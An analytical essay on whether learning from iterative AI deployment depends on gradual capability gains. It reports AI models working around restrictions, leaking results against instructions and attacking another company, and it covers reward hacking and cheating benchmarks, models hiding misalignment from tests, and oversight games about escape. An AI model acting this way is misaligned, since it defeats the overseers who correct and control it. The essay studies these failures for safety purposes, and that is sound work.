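# Does learning from AI deployment require gradual capability gains?

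## The argument for learning by deployment, and four meanings of "gradual"

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing increasingly capable AI systems in stages, so that developers and society can learn from each one before the next. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is its best-known advocate, and Google DeepMind bases its safety plans on a similar assumption of continuity. The idea comes from engineering, where people put a product into use, see how it fails, and fix the faults in the next version. Advocates apply it to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. They expect it to keep working up to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that is generally smarter than humans, and on to superintelligence, which would far surpass humans.

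Whether learning from deployment can work depends partly on how much changes between one system and the next. A lesson from this year's model helps with next year's only if the two are alike in the respects that matter, and only if someone has had time to learn it. The argument therefore seems to need gradual progress. But people use "gradual", "continuous" and "slow" to mean several different things, some of which would give the argument little support.

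### From GPT-2 to the "continuous world"

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) states the argument most plainly. The company wrote that it used to picture AGI as a single moment when AI went from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. OpenAI argues that if progress is discontinuous, a developer can prepare only by treating today's weak systems with more caution than they appear to need. If progress is continuous, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, and deployment "aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI's case for learning by deployment is therefore conditional on continuous progress.

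Its example of the discontinuous approach was GPT-2, a language model. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that the company had trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and would not release it, because it feared people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. OpenAI released a much smaller version, described the decision as an experiment, and promised to discuss it again in six months. In May it released a medium-sized version and adopted the term "staged release" for releasing a family of models one at a time, with a pause after each to study the effects. It released a third version in August and the full model in November.

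By 2023, OpenAI had a general policy of deploying less powerful versions of its technology first, to minimise situations with only "one shot to get it right". *Planning for AGI and beyond* said that a gradual transition was better than a sudden one and that a slower takeoff was easier to make safe. But near the end, it also said that AGI able to accelerate its own progress could change things surprisingly quickly, and that even a transition with a slow start would go "pretty quickly in the final stages". So OpenAI expected the transition to stop being gradual when the stakes were highest, and it suggested that developers might have to coordinate to slow down. OpenAI returned to that idea in November 2026 in *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

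Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who co-wrote the 2019 announcement of GPT-2, disputes the 2025 account of it. According to *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), he argued that the launch was already iterative deployment, because OpenAI released GPT-2 incrementally and shared lessons at each step. He also said that none of the caution rested on a belief that AGI would come suddenly. He worried that the 2025 account sets up a burden of proof under which a developer keeps shipping until someone produces overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

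The 2019 documents mostly support him. In the announcement, OpenAI gave misuse by people as its reason for holding back and did not say whether AGI would arrive suddenly. But the stages were partly an afterthought, since MIT Technology Review described the May decision as a revision of OpenAI's earlier stance. Holding back was also partly practice for later publication decisions. OpenAI admitted in February that it was not sure the decision was right, and justified the experiment partly by saying that AI researchers would eventually need norms for what to publish. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, called the worry about GPT-2 misplaced but credited it with leading the company to iterative deployment, which is close to Brundage's point.

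It matters who is right, because if GPT-2's release was iterative deployment, a developer can hold a strong system back and still be learning by deployment. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, makes a related point in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*: GPT-2 looks harmless only in hindsight. Releasing it in stages let OpenAI test whether it was harmless while the company could still stop the release, since nobody can recall a model's weights after publishing them.

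### Two claims in one argument

The case for iterative deployment includes two claims, and the evidence for each is different. The first is that a lab can find the faults in one model and fix them in the next. The second is that society can adapt its laws, defences and habits to each level of capability before a higher one arrives.

The best early record of what a developer learns from deployment is OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), which covers about two years of giving outsiders access to GPT-3 and related models. The company had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but it stopped hundreds of actors who wanted GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and the role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had also capped the length of generated text because it expected propagandists to want long articles. A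 pilot study showed that the cap had little effect on violations, and the company came to think that short posts amplifying misleading content might be the greater risk. It also built classifiers for harmful content and used them to filter training data, so experience with deployed models informed the training of new ones.

That is decent evidence that deployment teaches things research alone would miss, but it is too narrow to support the whole argument. The surprises were mostly about what people did with a model, and OpenAI ran the service and could shut a customer out. A model that itself pursues the wrong aims is a different sort of fault. In the 2025 statement, OpenAI concedes that insights from earlier models are useful but "not definitive" for future systems and training methods.

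The claim about society is that it needs time to adapt. OpenAI's 2023 post says a gradual transition gives people time to understand what is happening, experience the benefits and downsides for themselves, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. Altman wrote in 2026 that society has to contend with each successive level of capability, and that this takes time. Elsewhere OpenAI writes about "AI resilience" and compares AI with the car, which became broadly beneficial only because societies added protections such as seatbelts.

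GPT-2 shows that one of the two claims can hold without the other. In August 2019 OpenAI estimated that a tool for spotting machine-written text would probably need to be 99.9 to 99.99 percent accurate, while existing methods reached the low to mid-90s. Three months later OpenAI released the full model with a detector that caught about 95 percent of its output, and said that this was too low for use on its own. The lab had learned a good deal in nine months, but the defence that everyone else would have relied on was still not ready. This seems to have had little effect, since OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but the same gap would have mattered with a more dangerous model.

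A pace that suits a lab may therefore be far too fast for a legislature. OpenAI allows for this in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), which contrasts two schools of thought. The first holds that AI is a "normal technology" like the printing press or the internet, and that people will have a chance to adapt. The second holds that superintelligence will develop and spread at a speed humanity has not seen before. If the second view is right, the company wrote, typical regulation probably cannot do much.

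### What "gradual" can mean

OpenAI's 2025 statement does not make clear which kind of continuity it means. A staff writer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns against building superintelligence, raised this problem in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, which does not represent the whole institute's views. In AI forecasting, "continuous" usually means that new observations follow the trend in past data. Continuity in this sense makes change predictable, which is little comfort if the predicted change is an upheaval. OpenAI may instead have meant "slow and gradual", but in the same statement it forecasts a world more different from today's than today's is from the 1500s. The MIRI writer takes this to mean centuries of change within a few years.

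That reading goes slightly beyond the text. OpenAI wrote that the transformative impact would *start* within a few years and gave no date for the rest. The response therefore overstates the contradiction, but its complaint about clarity is still fair, because a reader cannot tell from OpenAI's statement how fast the company expects things to go. "Gradual" has at least four possible meanings here.

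Progress can be smooth relative to its inputs, which are the compute, data and research effort that go into AI. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo looked like a leap when people plotted Go-playing strength against time. *Continuity Assumptions*, a LessWrong essay, observes that the jump is much less pronounced when strength is plotted against something like learning effort. Progress that is smooth in this sense can still be fast, because the inputs can surge. For example, a compute overhang is existing computing power that could be put to use quickly, allowing a large gain in a short time. OpenAI has argued that reaching AGI sooner would leave a smaller overhang. A developer who drew on an overhang could surprise everyone even if capability rose with compute exactly as the existing curve predicted.

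Progress can also be slow in calendar time. Suppose some measure of capability doubles every year, and finding and fixing a serious fault takes three months. The systems in use become about 19 percent stronger in that time. If the measure doubles every week instead, the growth is just as smooth, but capability multiplies by 2¹³, or roughly 8,000, over the same thirteen weeks.

Much of the confusion between smoothness and slowness comes from the word "takeoff", which refers to the period in which AI goes from around human level to far beyond it. An intelligence explosion is a takeoff in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. Researchers have long used "slow takeoff" to mean a smooth one. The forum writer Raemon objects in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* that a smooth takeoff may well take less calendar time than an abrupt one, because useful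 AI starts contributing to AI development earlier. He prefers the terms "smooth" and "sharp".

A third meaning is small steps between the systems that people actually use. This meaning is the closest to deployment, and these steps can differ in size from those in the lab. OpenAI already had the largest version of GPT-2 when it released the smallest, so it split one large step into four for the public. Its partners at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from different versions, out of 10. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full 1.5-billion model 6.91. OpenAI cited the small size of that last increase as one reason for releasing the full model. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, was describing steps of this size when he told Nolan that iterative deployment works best with very frequent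 releases and minor changes between them. He doubted that OpenAI's systems would always fit that description. Steps can be large for the public even where research is smooth, if a company releases rarely or keeps its best systems for internal use. And a release does not guarantee that people learn what a system can do. In late 2025 OpenAI called the gap between how most people used AI and what it could do "immense".

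Finally, "gradual" can mean that no system suddenly crosses a threshold of danger. A model might get slightly better each month at breaking into computers, until one month it becomes good enough to copy itself out of its developer's servers. A commenter on *Continuity Assumptions* argued that if today's system has a way to kill everyone and yesterday's didn't, that difference is important however little else has changed. The essay's author replied that the aim should be a path on which no single AI ever gets such an option. The commenter thought this desirable but probably unrealistic, because defences would have to stay ahead of attack in many areas at once.

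Mowshowitz disagrees with OpenAI about this fourth meaning. He supports iterative deployment for now, but rejects the assumption that there will be no phase changes, points at which existing precautions stop working or no longer match the threat. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* he argues that safeguards are likely to fail at the same time as more dangerous capabilities arrive, because the capabilities are a main cause of the failures. Deployment is then worthwhile only if developers also use it to work out when to stop.

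### Steep but unbroken

Continuity still has some value. *Continuity Assumptions* distinguishes a discontinuity from a very steep curve. A discontinuity is like the Heaviside step function, which jumps from 0 to 1 without taking any value in between. A steep curve can look the same from a distance, but it passes through every intermediate value.

The intermediate values help because they correspond to systems that are quite general but still bad at planning a takeover, or that try to deceive and do it clumsily. In the essay's toy example, a developer tests a model on a set of deception tasks throughout training. If ability grows continuously, the model does not go from hopeless at deception to lethal in a single training step, so at some point the developer catches it deceiving badly, learns from that, and has evidence to show others. There is then probably more than one chance to get alignment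 right, and an aligned system of modest strength might help with the next. If ability grows discontinuously, the developer learns nothing from the tests until it is too late.

How much this helps depends on how long the middle lasts. A simple S-shaped curve, f(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−kt)), where t is time and k sets the steepness, climbs from 10 to 90 percent of its full height in 2 ln 9 / k, or about 4.4/k. With time in weeks, the middle lasts 44 weeks if k = 0.1 and about three days if k = 10. Both curves are continuous and include every intermediate system, but on the second curve nobody would have time to study those systems.

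Commenters under the essay questioned this point. One imagined a new algorithm that trains from the level of a preschooler to superintelligence in 24 hours, and asked what practical difference continuity would make. The author answered that a developer with automatic oversight could still halt the run partway, and would probably have such oversight if a smaller AI disaster had come first. Another commenter objected that a misaligned system might fake a plateau at human level until it had grown much stronger. A third put the boundary where the transition outpaces one's "OODA loop", a military term for the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting.

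The commenter who proposed the 24-hour case expected the climb to take a year or two, but thought this would hardly be better because the hard safety problems would take longer to solve and competition would rule out a pause. The essay's author thought there was a decent chance that developers would stop at or before human level. Both expected capabilities to grow at much the same pace, but they disagreed about how long the fixes would take and whether developers would stop if they saw progress speed up.

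## How a failure becomes a fix, and where the size of the step matters

A correction cycle is the sequence from a failure occurring to a tested fix working in the systems that need it, and it has six steps. A failure occurs, and people are still able to respond afterward. Someone notices the failure and finds its cause. Developers make a fix and test it, and the fix keeps working in the next, stronger system. If any step fails, the whole cycle fails, and a large gain in capability harms some steps more than others.

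OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a real cycle of failure and fix. The company had built a model to work on its own for very long periods, and it had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited, monitored internal use, the model behaved in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes acted outside its limits. OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations based on the failures, trained the model further, and added a monitor that reviews a whole session, not just single actions, and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed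 to be of low severity. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no further serious circumvention.

This is what advocates of iterative deployment have in mind, and it shows that the cycle can work on a frontier model. However, OpenAI's account does not give the length of the pause or the share of misbehaviour that the safeguards caught. Several steps were also easier in this case than they might be in others.

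### Failures that arrive early and stay small

The first step is for the fault to become visible, because developers cannot learn from one that never does. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, agrees with *Continuity Assumptions* that continuous progress would reveal faults in good time. In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), he expects that if a tendency to pursue unwanted goals covertly is growing, it will cause larger and larger failures across a long series of models. He allows that people might explain those failures away, but in that case humanity would have missed many chances rather than had only one.

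Larger capability gains hinder this step because fewer systems then lie between the harmless failures and the catastrophic ones. OpenAI's case partly supports Barak, since a problem appeared in a more persistent model while the consequences were still minor. But earlier models had stopped too soon for the problem to appear, so nobody could have learned about it from them.

Some failures become visible late, even when capability grows gradually. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that humanity probably survives if people can see problems and iterate on them, so the worlds in which AI kills everyone are mostly those where that loop breaks. A sudden takeoff could break it, but he does not consider this among the most robust reasons. His historical example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly. A laboratory test would have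 had to run for decades, at large scale, to reveal the harm.

In another of his examples, someone asks an AI system to design a cheap fusion generator for the home. The design works as advertised and spreads around the world. Nobody asks whether it could easily be turned into a bomb, because no failed test gave them a reason to. In these examples, the loop fails because the feedback is too slow or because people don't know what to look for, and neither involves a jump in capability.

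The second step is surviving the failure, which has mostly been easy so far. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving AI agents. An AI classifier rated 40.7 percent of them as negligible and 38.1 percent as minor, meaning that the user could recover what was lost. It rated another 17.1 percent as hard to recover from and 3.4 percent as involving irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people choose what to post about, so these shares are only a rough guide. Even when one user suffers an irreversible loss, the developer can usually still fix the fault for everyone else.

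OpenAI's long-running model shows how much this can depend on luck. The model once posted its results on a public website, despite instructions to report them only inside the company. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work. The leak did little harm because the method was just a better way to train a small language model. If the model had leaked something dangerous, people would likewise have seen it before OpenAI closed the post.

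Capability affects this step more directly than any other, because the same fault does more damage in a more capable system, and some failures would leave no chance to try again. Not all recent failures have stayed inside the company responsible. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in July 2026 other internal OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

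### What a weaker overseer can notice

Wentworth's argument is strongest on the third step. He describes a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop their programs from reporting errors, so the programs fail silently and customers are no better off. Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to behave in ways that people rate highly, has the same flaw. It fixes some problems but also favours faults that those people tend to overlook. He stresses that this happens even with weak models, so an organisation can break the noticing step even if its models become no more capable.

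One reply is that iterative design can work to different degrees, because fields differ in how quickly they get feedback, how good it is and how often they can try again. Researchers can also sometimes restate a problem that looks impossible to iterate on so that they can test parts of it. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, is an attempt to make hidden faults visible enough to iterate on. The reply seems right, and it makes Wentworth's argument less absolute. The more useful question is then how well developers can still detect faults as systems get stronger.

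Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure this by having AI models play games in which one side, the "Guard", tries to catch or stop the other, the "Houdini". They scored both sides with Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If the Guard's rating in a game is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the Guard wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

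A Guard that is 400 points weaker at the game therefore wins about 9 percent of the time. General ability does not translate equally into skill at every game, so the estimated success rates for oversight vary when the models differ by 400 points in general ability. Oversight would succeed 51.7 percent of the time in a debate before a judge, 13.5 percent in Mafia (a party game about deception), 10.0 percent in finding backdoors hidden in code, and 9.4 percent in preventing an escape in a role-played scenario. The rates fell further when the system under oversight was stronger.

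These estimates are for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. Gradual progress gives each overseer a smaller gap, but it also adds steps, all of which must succeed. Suppose that skill at the game rises point for point with general ability, and that Guard and Houdini are evenly matched when their general ability is equal. By the formula, one step of 400 points succeeds 9.1 percent of the time. Two steps of 200 points each succeed 24 percent of the time, so the chance that both succeed is only 5.8 percent. Unless the overseer has some advantage, splitting the gap into smaller steps always lowers the overall chance of success.

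If the Guard has a 200-point advantage at equal ability and the whole climb is 500 points, climbing in one step succeeds about 15 percent of the time, in two steps about 18 percent, and in five steps 11 percent. Smaller steps help only up to a point, and only if the task favours the overseer to begin with.

The calculation is probably too pessimistic about the present, because in it a single missed deception ends the process. Developers today can miss something, see the damage and try again. The calculation is more realistic for a fault that nobody ever notices, since the flawed model might then be trusted to oversee the next one.

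OpenAI's long-running model was easy to catch by this standard because, in at least one incident, it described what it was doing in comments to the user and in its written reasoning. Developers cannot rely on models to do this. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step computer tasks that they could complete honestly or by a shortcut. (Reward hacking means cheating on a task to score well.) Among the models that show their reasoning, 72 percent of the cheating episodes came with an explicit rationale, so a monitor that reads only the reasoning would miss the other 28 percent.

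Cheating also makes it harder for a developer to tell how large the last step in capability was, because a model that cheats can appear to have an ability it lacks. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations.

A company may also notice a failure long before anyone else can. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) says that OpenAI seems to have known about another incident involving its agents for many months before the public did. If so, the company could have been working on a fix before society started its own cycle.

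### Finding the cause

The most developed plan for the middle of the cycle is *Putting up Bumpers*, from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Anthropic would audit a model several times during training and look for warning signs with many largely independent methods, including interpretability, attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and monitoring after release. If a warning sign appeared, researchers would look for its approximate cause, rewind the later stages of training as far as necessary, and try again. They would repeat this until the warning signs stopped. If the model kept failing in the same ways, they would have to change the plan.

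The plan does not require a theory of alignment, but it relies on two bets: that a fairly small number of rounds will produce a model that sets off no alarms, and that such a model is very likely to be aligned. Anthropic says it is not certain of either.

To find the cause, researchers might read training logs, search the data, test versions of the model from different points in training and run small experiments. In easy cases the cause is a badly designed reward or a batch of mislabelled data. Anthropic reports that it found signs of reward hacking in partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 and partially reduced the problem by adjusting the model's training. Researchers aim to fix the cause rather than just hide the first symptoms, but under time pressure they may find it hard to tell which they have done.

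OpenAI's case shows the difficulty. The company found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, and that training for this skill kept the model aligned for longer. Forgetting could explain why a model ignores an instruction, but it does not obviously explain why this model also knowingly worked around a restriction. Several of the other changes were to the monitoring and controls around the model. OpenAI designed the replay to evaluate the new monitoring, so it is weaker evidence of how far the model's tendencies had changed. The replay was also inexact, because the model did not always attempt the same misbehaviour again.

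Large gains probably make the cause of a failure harder to find. A developer who has changed the data, the training method and the amount of computing power at once has more possible causes to check than one who has changed a single thing. Repairs may also cost more. Anthropic warns that each new attempt could mean discarding much of an expensive training run, and that the plan then works only if competition and regulation leave developers enough time.

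But small steps also have a drawback. Each time a developer finds a fault, changes the training and reruns the same tests, this selects somewhat for models whose faults the tests cannot detect. Anthropic thinks it plausible that, with excellent versions of all its methods, developers could repeat this cycle thousands of times without making the tests much less reliable. With only two or three methods and some bad luck, a few repetitions might be enough for a misaligned model to pass. Dividing progress into more generations gives developers more practice, but if each generation needs its own repairs, it also makes the tests less reliable sooner.

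### When only the symptom goes away

Some alignment researchers expect observed misbehaviour to fall to zero if alignment fails. Models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested, and companies have commercial reasons to train away whatever their customers complain about. Either could remove the symptoms but leave the cause, which would look like progress. Wentworth considers this one of the most likely ways for alignment to fail. In his version, an organisation sees some problems in advance, tries to train them away, and ends up with problems that are harder to notice.

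The best public comparison of how often current models cheat is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Gray Swan gave 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each one cheated. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in 1.1 percent of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the tracker's rates for some of the other models, including 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

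These numbers are encouraging for the view that failures can be corrected. Cheating does not have to rise with capability, since some of the strongest models cheat least. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 percent of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1 percent. The confidence intervals are wide (1.2 to 7.8 percent for Opus 5.5), but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be noise. GPT-6.2 Astra came out about four months after OpenAI described the problems with its long-running model, so corrections of that kind may partly explain its low rate.

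The rates cannot show why a model behaved well. A model with no inclination to cheat and a model that has learned to avoid the kinds of cheating its developer checks for could get the same score. Telling them apart requires an experiment that changes the situation, and several researchers have run such experiments.

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested the simplest fix, telling the model not to cheat. He gave 22 models a set of cybersecurity tasks with different instructions. The strictest version listed the prohibited behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The cheating rate fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. But four models cheated more under the strictest instructions, and some of the remaining cheating changed from one type to another. A developer who had monitored only the original type would have overestimated how well the fix worked.

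Catching a cheat may not stop it from spreading either. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models, in which agents could see what their teammates had submitted. After an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34 percent of agents still cheated. That figure is hard to interpret because 33 percent of agents in a different experiment cheated with no example to copy. The result for new tasks is clearer. Of the agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70 percent cheated again on a fresh problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record. In a multi-agent system, a fix may therefore have to address what the other agents have seen as well as the agent that failed.

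So there is good evidence that fixes are often partial, but none of it shows a model deliberately hiding a bad aim until the tests are over. In both studies people could measure the cheating that remained. They could not have done so if observed misbehaviour had fallen to zero because the model was hiding it. Anthropic reports that it has seen essentially no natural case of misalignment that thorough testing before release clearly could not have caught. This is limited reassurance about current models, since a developer is unlikely to have a record of the cases its methods miss.

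### Whether the fix holds in a stronger system

The last step is transfer, the degree to which a lesson or fix from one system still holds for a stronger one. OpenAI's cycle began with a failure of transfer, because the company had designed its tests for models that worked over shorter periods. At the end of the cycle, OpenAI restored access to long-running models under new safeguards and watched them for several weeks. This does not show whether those safeguards would hold for a much more capable successor.

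Thaman offers some indirect evidence. Each task in the benchmark had a standard version and a harder one with more data, tighter limits and more hidden checks. Both versions offered the same opportunities to cheat. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never cheated on the standard tasks, but cheated 1.8 and 1.2 percent of the time on the harder ones. The rate for OpenAI's o3 rose from 11.8 to 19.6 percent. The individual increases from zero are too small to be statistically significant, but the rate rose in all 13 models, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Thaman's explanation is that training suppresses cheating only while the honest solution remains manageable.

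The experiment gave the same models harder tasks, so it is not a direct test of transfer between model generations. But people give stronger models harder work, and a developer who had tested only the standard tasks would have believed that two of these models had stopped cheating. Changes to the models' environment worked better. When Thaman tightened access to files and checked the work more strictly, the average cheating rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, and the models completed about as many tasks as before. Thaman expects such measures to become less effective unless evaluators keep improving them, because better models may find subtler ways around them.

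Anthropic intended the bumpers only for early AGI, at around the level of human experts. Systems that are substantially superhuman at reasoning might not respond to existing alignment methods, and they might get past the tests in ways no human could have anticipated. Anthropic hopes that by then AI systems will be doing much of the safety research.

A commenter on Barak's essay described a case where gradual progress would help little. Suppose that misaligned models above some capability level, X, can reliably hide their misalignment, and that models can take over only at a much higher level, Y. Developers can then study misaligned models only below X, but their methods have to keep working up to Y. The models below X may also be poor examples of those above it, because they are bad at hiding. Going from X to Y in fifty steps instead of five would produce more models, but the extra models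 would not fail visibly. Barak's answer is, in effect, that a model is unlikely to be perfect at hiding its intentions while it still makes mistakes at everything else.

### Gain per correction cycle

The steps that depend on the size of the gain mostly depend on how far capability moves while people are still working on a fix. A simple formula expresses this:

gain per correction cycle = pace of progress × length of the cycle.

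In 2025 Barak cited a trend, from the research group METR, in which the length of the tasks that AI can complete roughly quadruples every year, which is two doublings per year. OpenAI did not publish the length of its correction cycle, but if a cycle takes eight weeks, the gain over that time is 2 × 8/52, or about 0.31 doublings. Since 2^0.31 is about 1.24, the strongest system in use when the fix is in place can handle tasks about 24 percent longer than the system that failed.

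A fix could plausibly still work after a gain of that size. But some faults take longer than eight weeks, and the gain compounds as the cycle gets longer. The figures below still assume two doublings per year.

| Assumed length of the cycle | Gain in doublings | Task length compared with the system that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks | 0.31 | 1.24 times |
| 6 months | 1 | 2 times |
| 1 year | 2 | 4 times |
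| 3 years | 6 | 64 times |

The six-month row is close to the conditions under which cheating rose in Thaman's experiment, where honest solutions took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard tasks and 23 on the harder ones, nearly double. The comparison is loose, because tool calls are a different measure from METR's task length and Thaman's models did not change. Still, it suggests that a single doubling can be enough to bring back a fault that seemed to have gone. The three-year row might represent a fault that needs new legislation. A fault that took decades to show, as leaded petrol's did, would be impossible to fix in time at anything like this pace, since thirty years would mean sixty doublings.

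The formula does not include the number of releases. At the same pace, a company could release a model every two weeks, each able to handle tasks about 5 percent longer than the last, or release one model after eight weeks with the full 24 percent gain. With releases every two weeks, the company could more easily tell which change had introduced a fault, and it might find failures sooner. But a fix that took eight weeks would have to work on a model four releases ahead of the one that failed, and the total gain would still be 24 percent. Frequent, minor updates can therefore look cautious even when the gain per correction cycle is large.

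Releasing rarely does not avoid the problem. If a company waits a year and then deploys a model that can handle tasks four times as long, there is no gain for most of the year, and then every cycle still open on the day of release includes the whole fourfold increase. An average pace would hide this jump, so any safe limit has to apply to the largest gain in any one cycle. Internal use counts too, since a company's own staff may be working with a much stronger system than the public has. If automated research raised the pace while the cycle stayed at eight weeks, the gain per cycle would rise in proportion.

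The formula reduces capability to one number, but a modest overall gain might include the one ability that makes a fault dangerous. It also assumes that the cycle finishes. If nobody notices a fault, or if a fix removes only the symptom, the cycle can continue indefinitely, and the gain keeps growing however slow progress is.

Nobody has established how much more capable models can become before a fix stops working, and the answer surely varies between faults. Closing a leaky file permission for every later model is easier than training away a tendency to deceive. But the argument for learning by deployment depends on such a limit existing and on developers staying below it. Small capability gains between generations do not guarantee that, because they can add up over many generations while a fault remains unfixed.

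## Sudden jumps in capability

A jump, or discontinuity, is a gain in capability far larger than past progress and current inputs would predict. Nobody builds the models in between, so developers miss the early, clumsy failures they would have learned from. Releasing more often would not help, because there are no intermediate models to release. Shortening the correction cycle would not help much either, because the whole gain arrives with a single model.

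### DeepMind's continuity assumption

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), assumes that such jumps will not happen. Under this assumption, which the paper calls "approximate continuity", general AI capabilities improve fairly smoothly and predictably with compute, data and research effort, without large jumps relative to those inputs. The assumption does not limit how fast capabilities improve in calendar time, so even very fast progress would fit it if the inputs had grown to match.

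Continuity lets DeepMind test its methods on today's models and discover which of its beliefs stop holding as capabilities improve. Shah and colleagues think that if a developer went in one step from current chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete, it would very likely miss some major problem. Continuity also lets a developer prepare for the systems it can foresee and leave arbitrarily powerful ones for later. It can improve its detection of misuse before models become better at hacking, and strengthen its sandboxes (isolated environments for running a model) before models can copy themselves out. This still takes foresight, but extrapolating trends is enough. Iterative deployment helps developers extrapolate, because users will probably find abilities that the company missed.

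Shah and colleagues can tolerate some surprises, within three limits:

- **Not too large.** No model should go from completely unable to do a task to doing it reliably in a single step. The harms they worry about most require complex plans, which an unreliable model would probably fail to carry out.
- **Not too frequent.** Surprises should be rare enough for developers to deal with each one at reasonable expense.
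- **Not too general.** A sudden improvement should affect one narrow ability. The model's other weaknesses will then probably limit what it can do with that ability in real life.

Less predictable progress requires wider safety margins. Suppose a developer thinks any model scoring above 60 percent on some test needs special safeguards. If its forecasts are accurate to within 1 point, it needs those safeguards ready for any model it expects to score above 59. If its forecasts can be off by 20 points, it needs them ready for every model with a forecast above 40, many of which will turn out not to need them. A developer can handle the occasional surprise by rushing to add safeguards, but Shah and colleagues consider this too expensive as a general strategy. If any model might turn out to have any ability, nobody could afford adequate protection.

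### How often other technologies have jumped

One way to estimate the chance of a jump is to look at the history of technology. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, measures a jump by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the previous rate of progress. By this measure, computer chess made a jump of a little over five years in 2007.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reports an unfinished search for jumps worth more than about ten years of progress, on natural measures that people want to improve. The search excludes cases where a measure goes from zero to something, because the first of anything, such as a new brand of scooter, would count as infinitely many years of progress. AI Impacts had verified around five examples, knew of several other likely ones, and called the base rate of such jumps across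 all technologies "extremely low". Shah and colleagues cite a later search by Katja Grace and colleagues, which found several events worth more than a century of past progress on at least one measure. Grace concluded that the base rate implies a relatively low probability of a jump in AI.

The researchers were looking for jumps, so their cases are not a random sample of technologies. They still found only a handful, which suggests that jumps are rare. But some equaled about a century of progress at the previous rate, so very large jumps happen, even on measures that people were already trying to improve.

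Shah and colleagues also give a reason to expect few jumps in a field as busy as AI. Thousands of researchers divide the work into many subproblems. If progress requires solving all of them, a breakthrough on one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If the solutions can substitute for one another, overall progress is the sum of many contributions, and the lucky and unlucky ones tend to cancel out. Suppose there are n independent contributions, each with average size μ and standard deviation σ. The standard deviation of the total, as a share of its average, is

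σ√n / (nμ) = σ / (μ√n).

If σ equals μ, a single contribution typically varies by 100 percent of its average size, but the sum of 100 contributions varies by only 10 percent of its own average.

The result depends heavily on the contributions being independent. If every pair has a correlation of 0.25, the total varies by about 51 percent, and adding more contributions barely reduces that variation. Shah and colleagues expect contributions to be only "at least partially decorrelated". A training method that improved mathematics, coding and planning at once would make the contributions move together. Shah and colleagues allow for this possibility, since a radically different method might start well above the existing trend, but they consider that unlikely.

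Some people argue that AGI will be an exception to the historical pattern. AI Impacts reviewed their arguments and found none convincing, though it regards the question as open. One argument is that intelligence might rest on a single simple insight, so whoever finds it would leap ahead. AI Impacts replies that jumps have been rare even though people have invented many simple things. Another argument is that a developer with one AGI could quickly run a huge number of copies. But people can copy any software, and each new program usually replaces one that was only slightly worse. Copying can therefore amplify a jump but seems unlikely to cause one.

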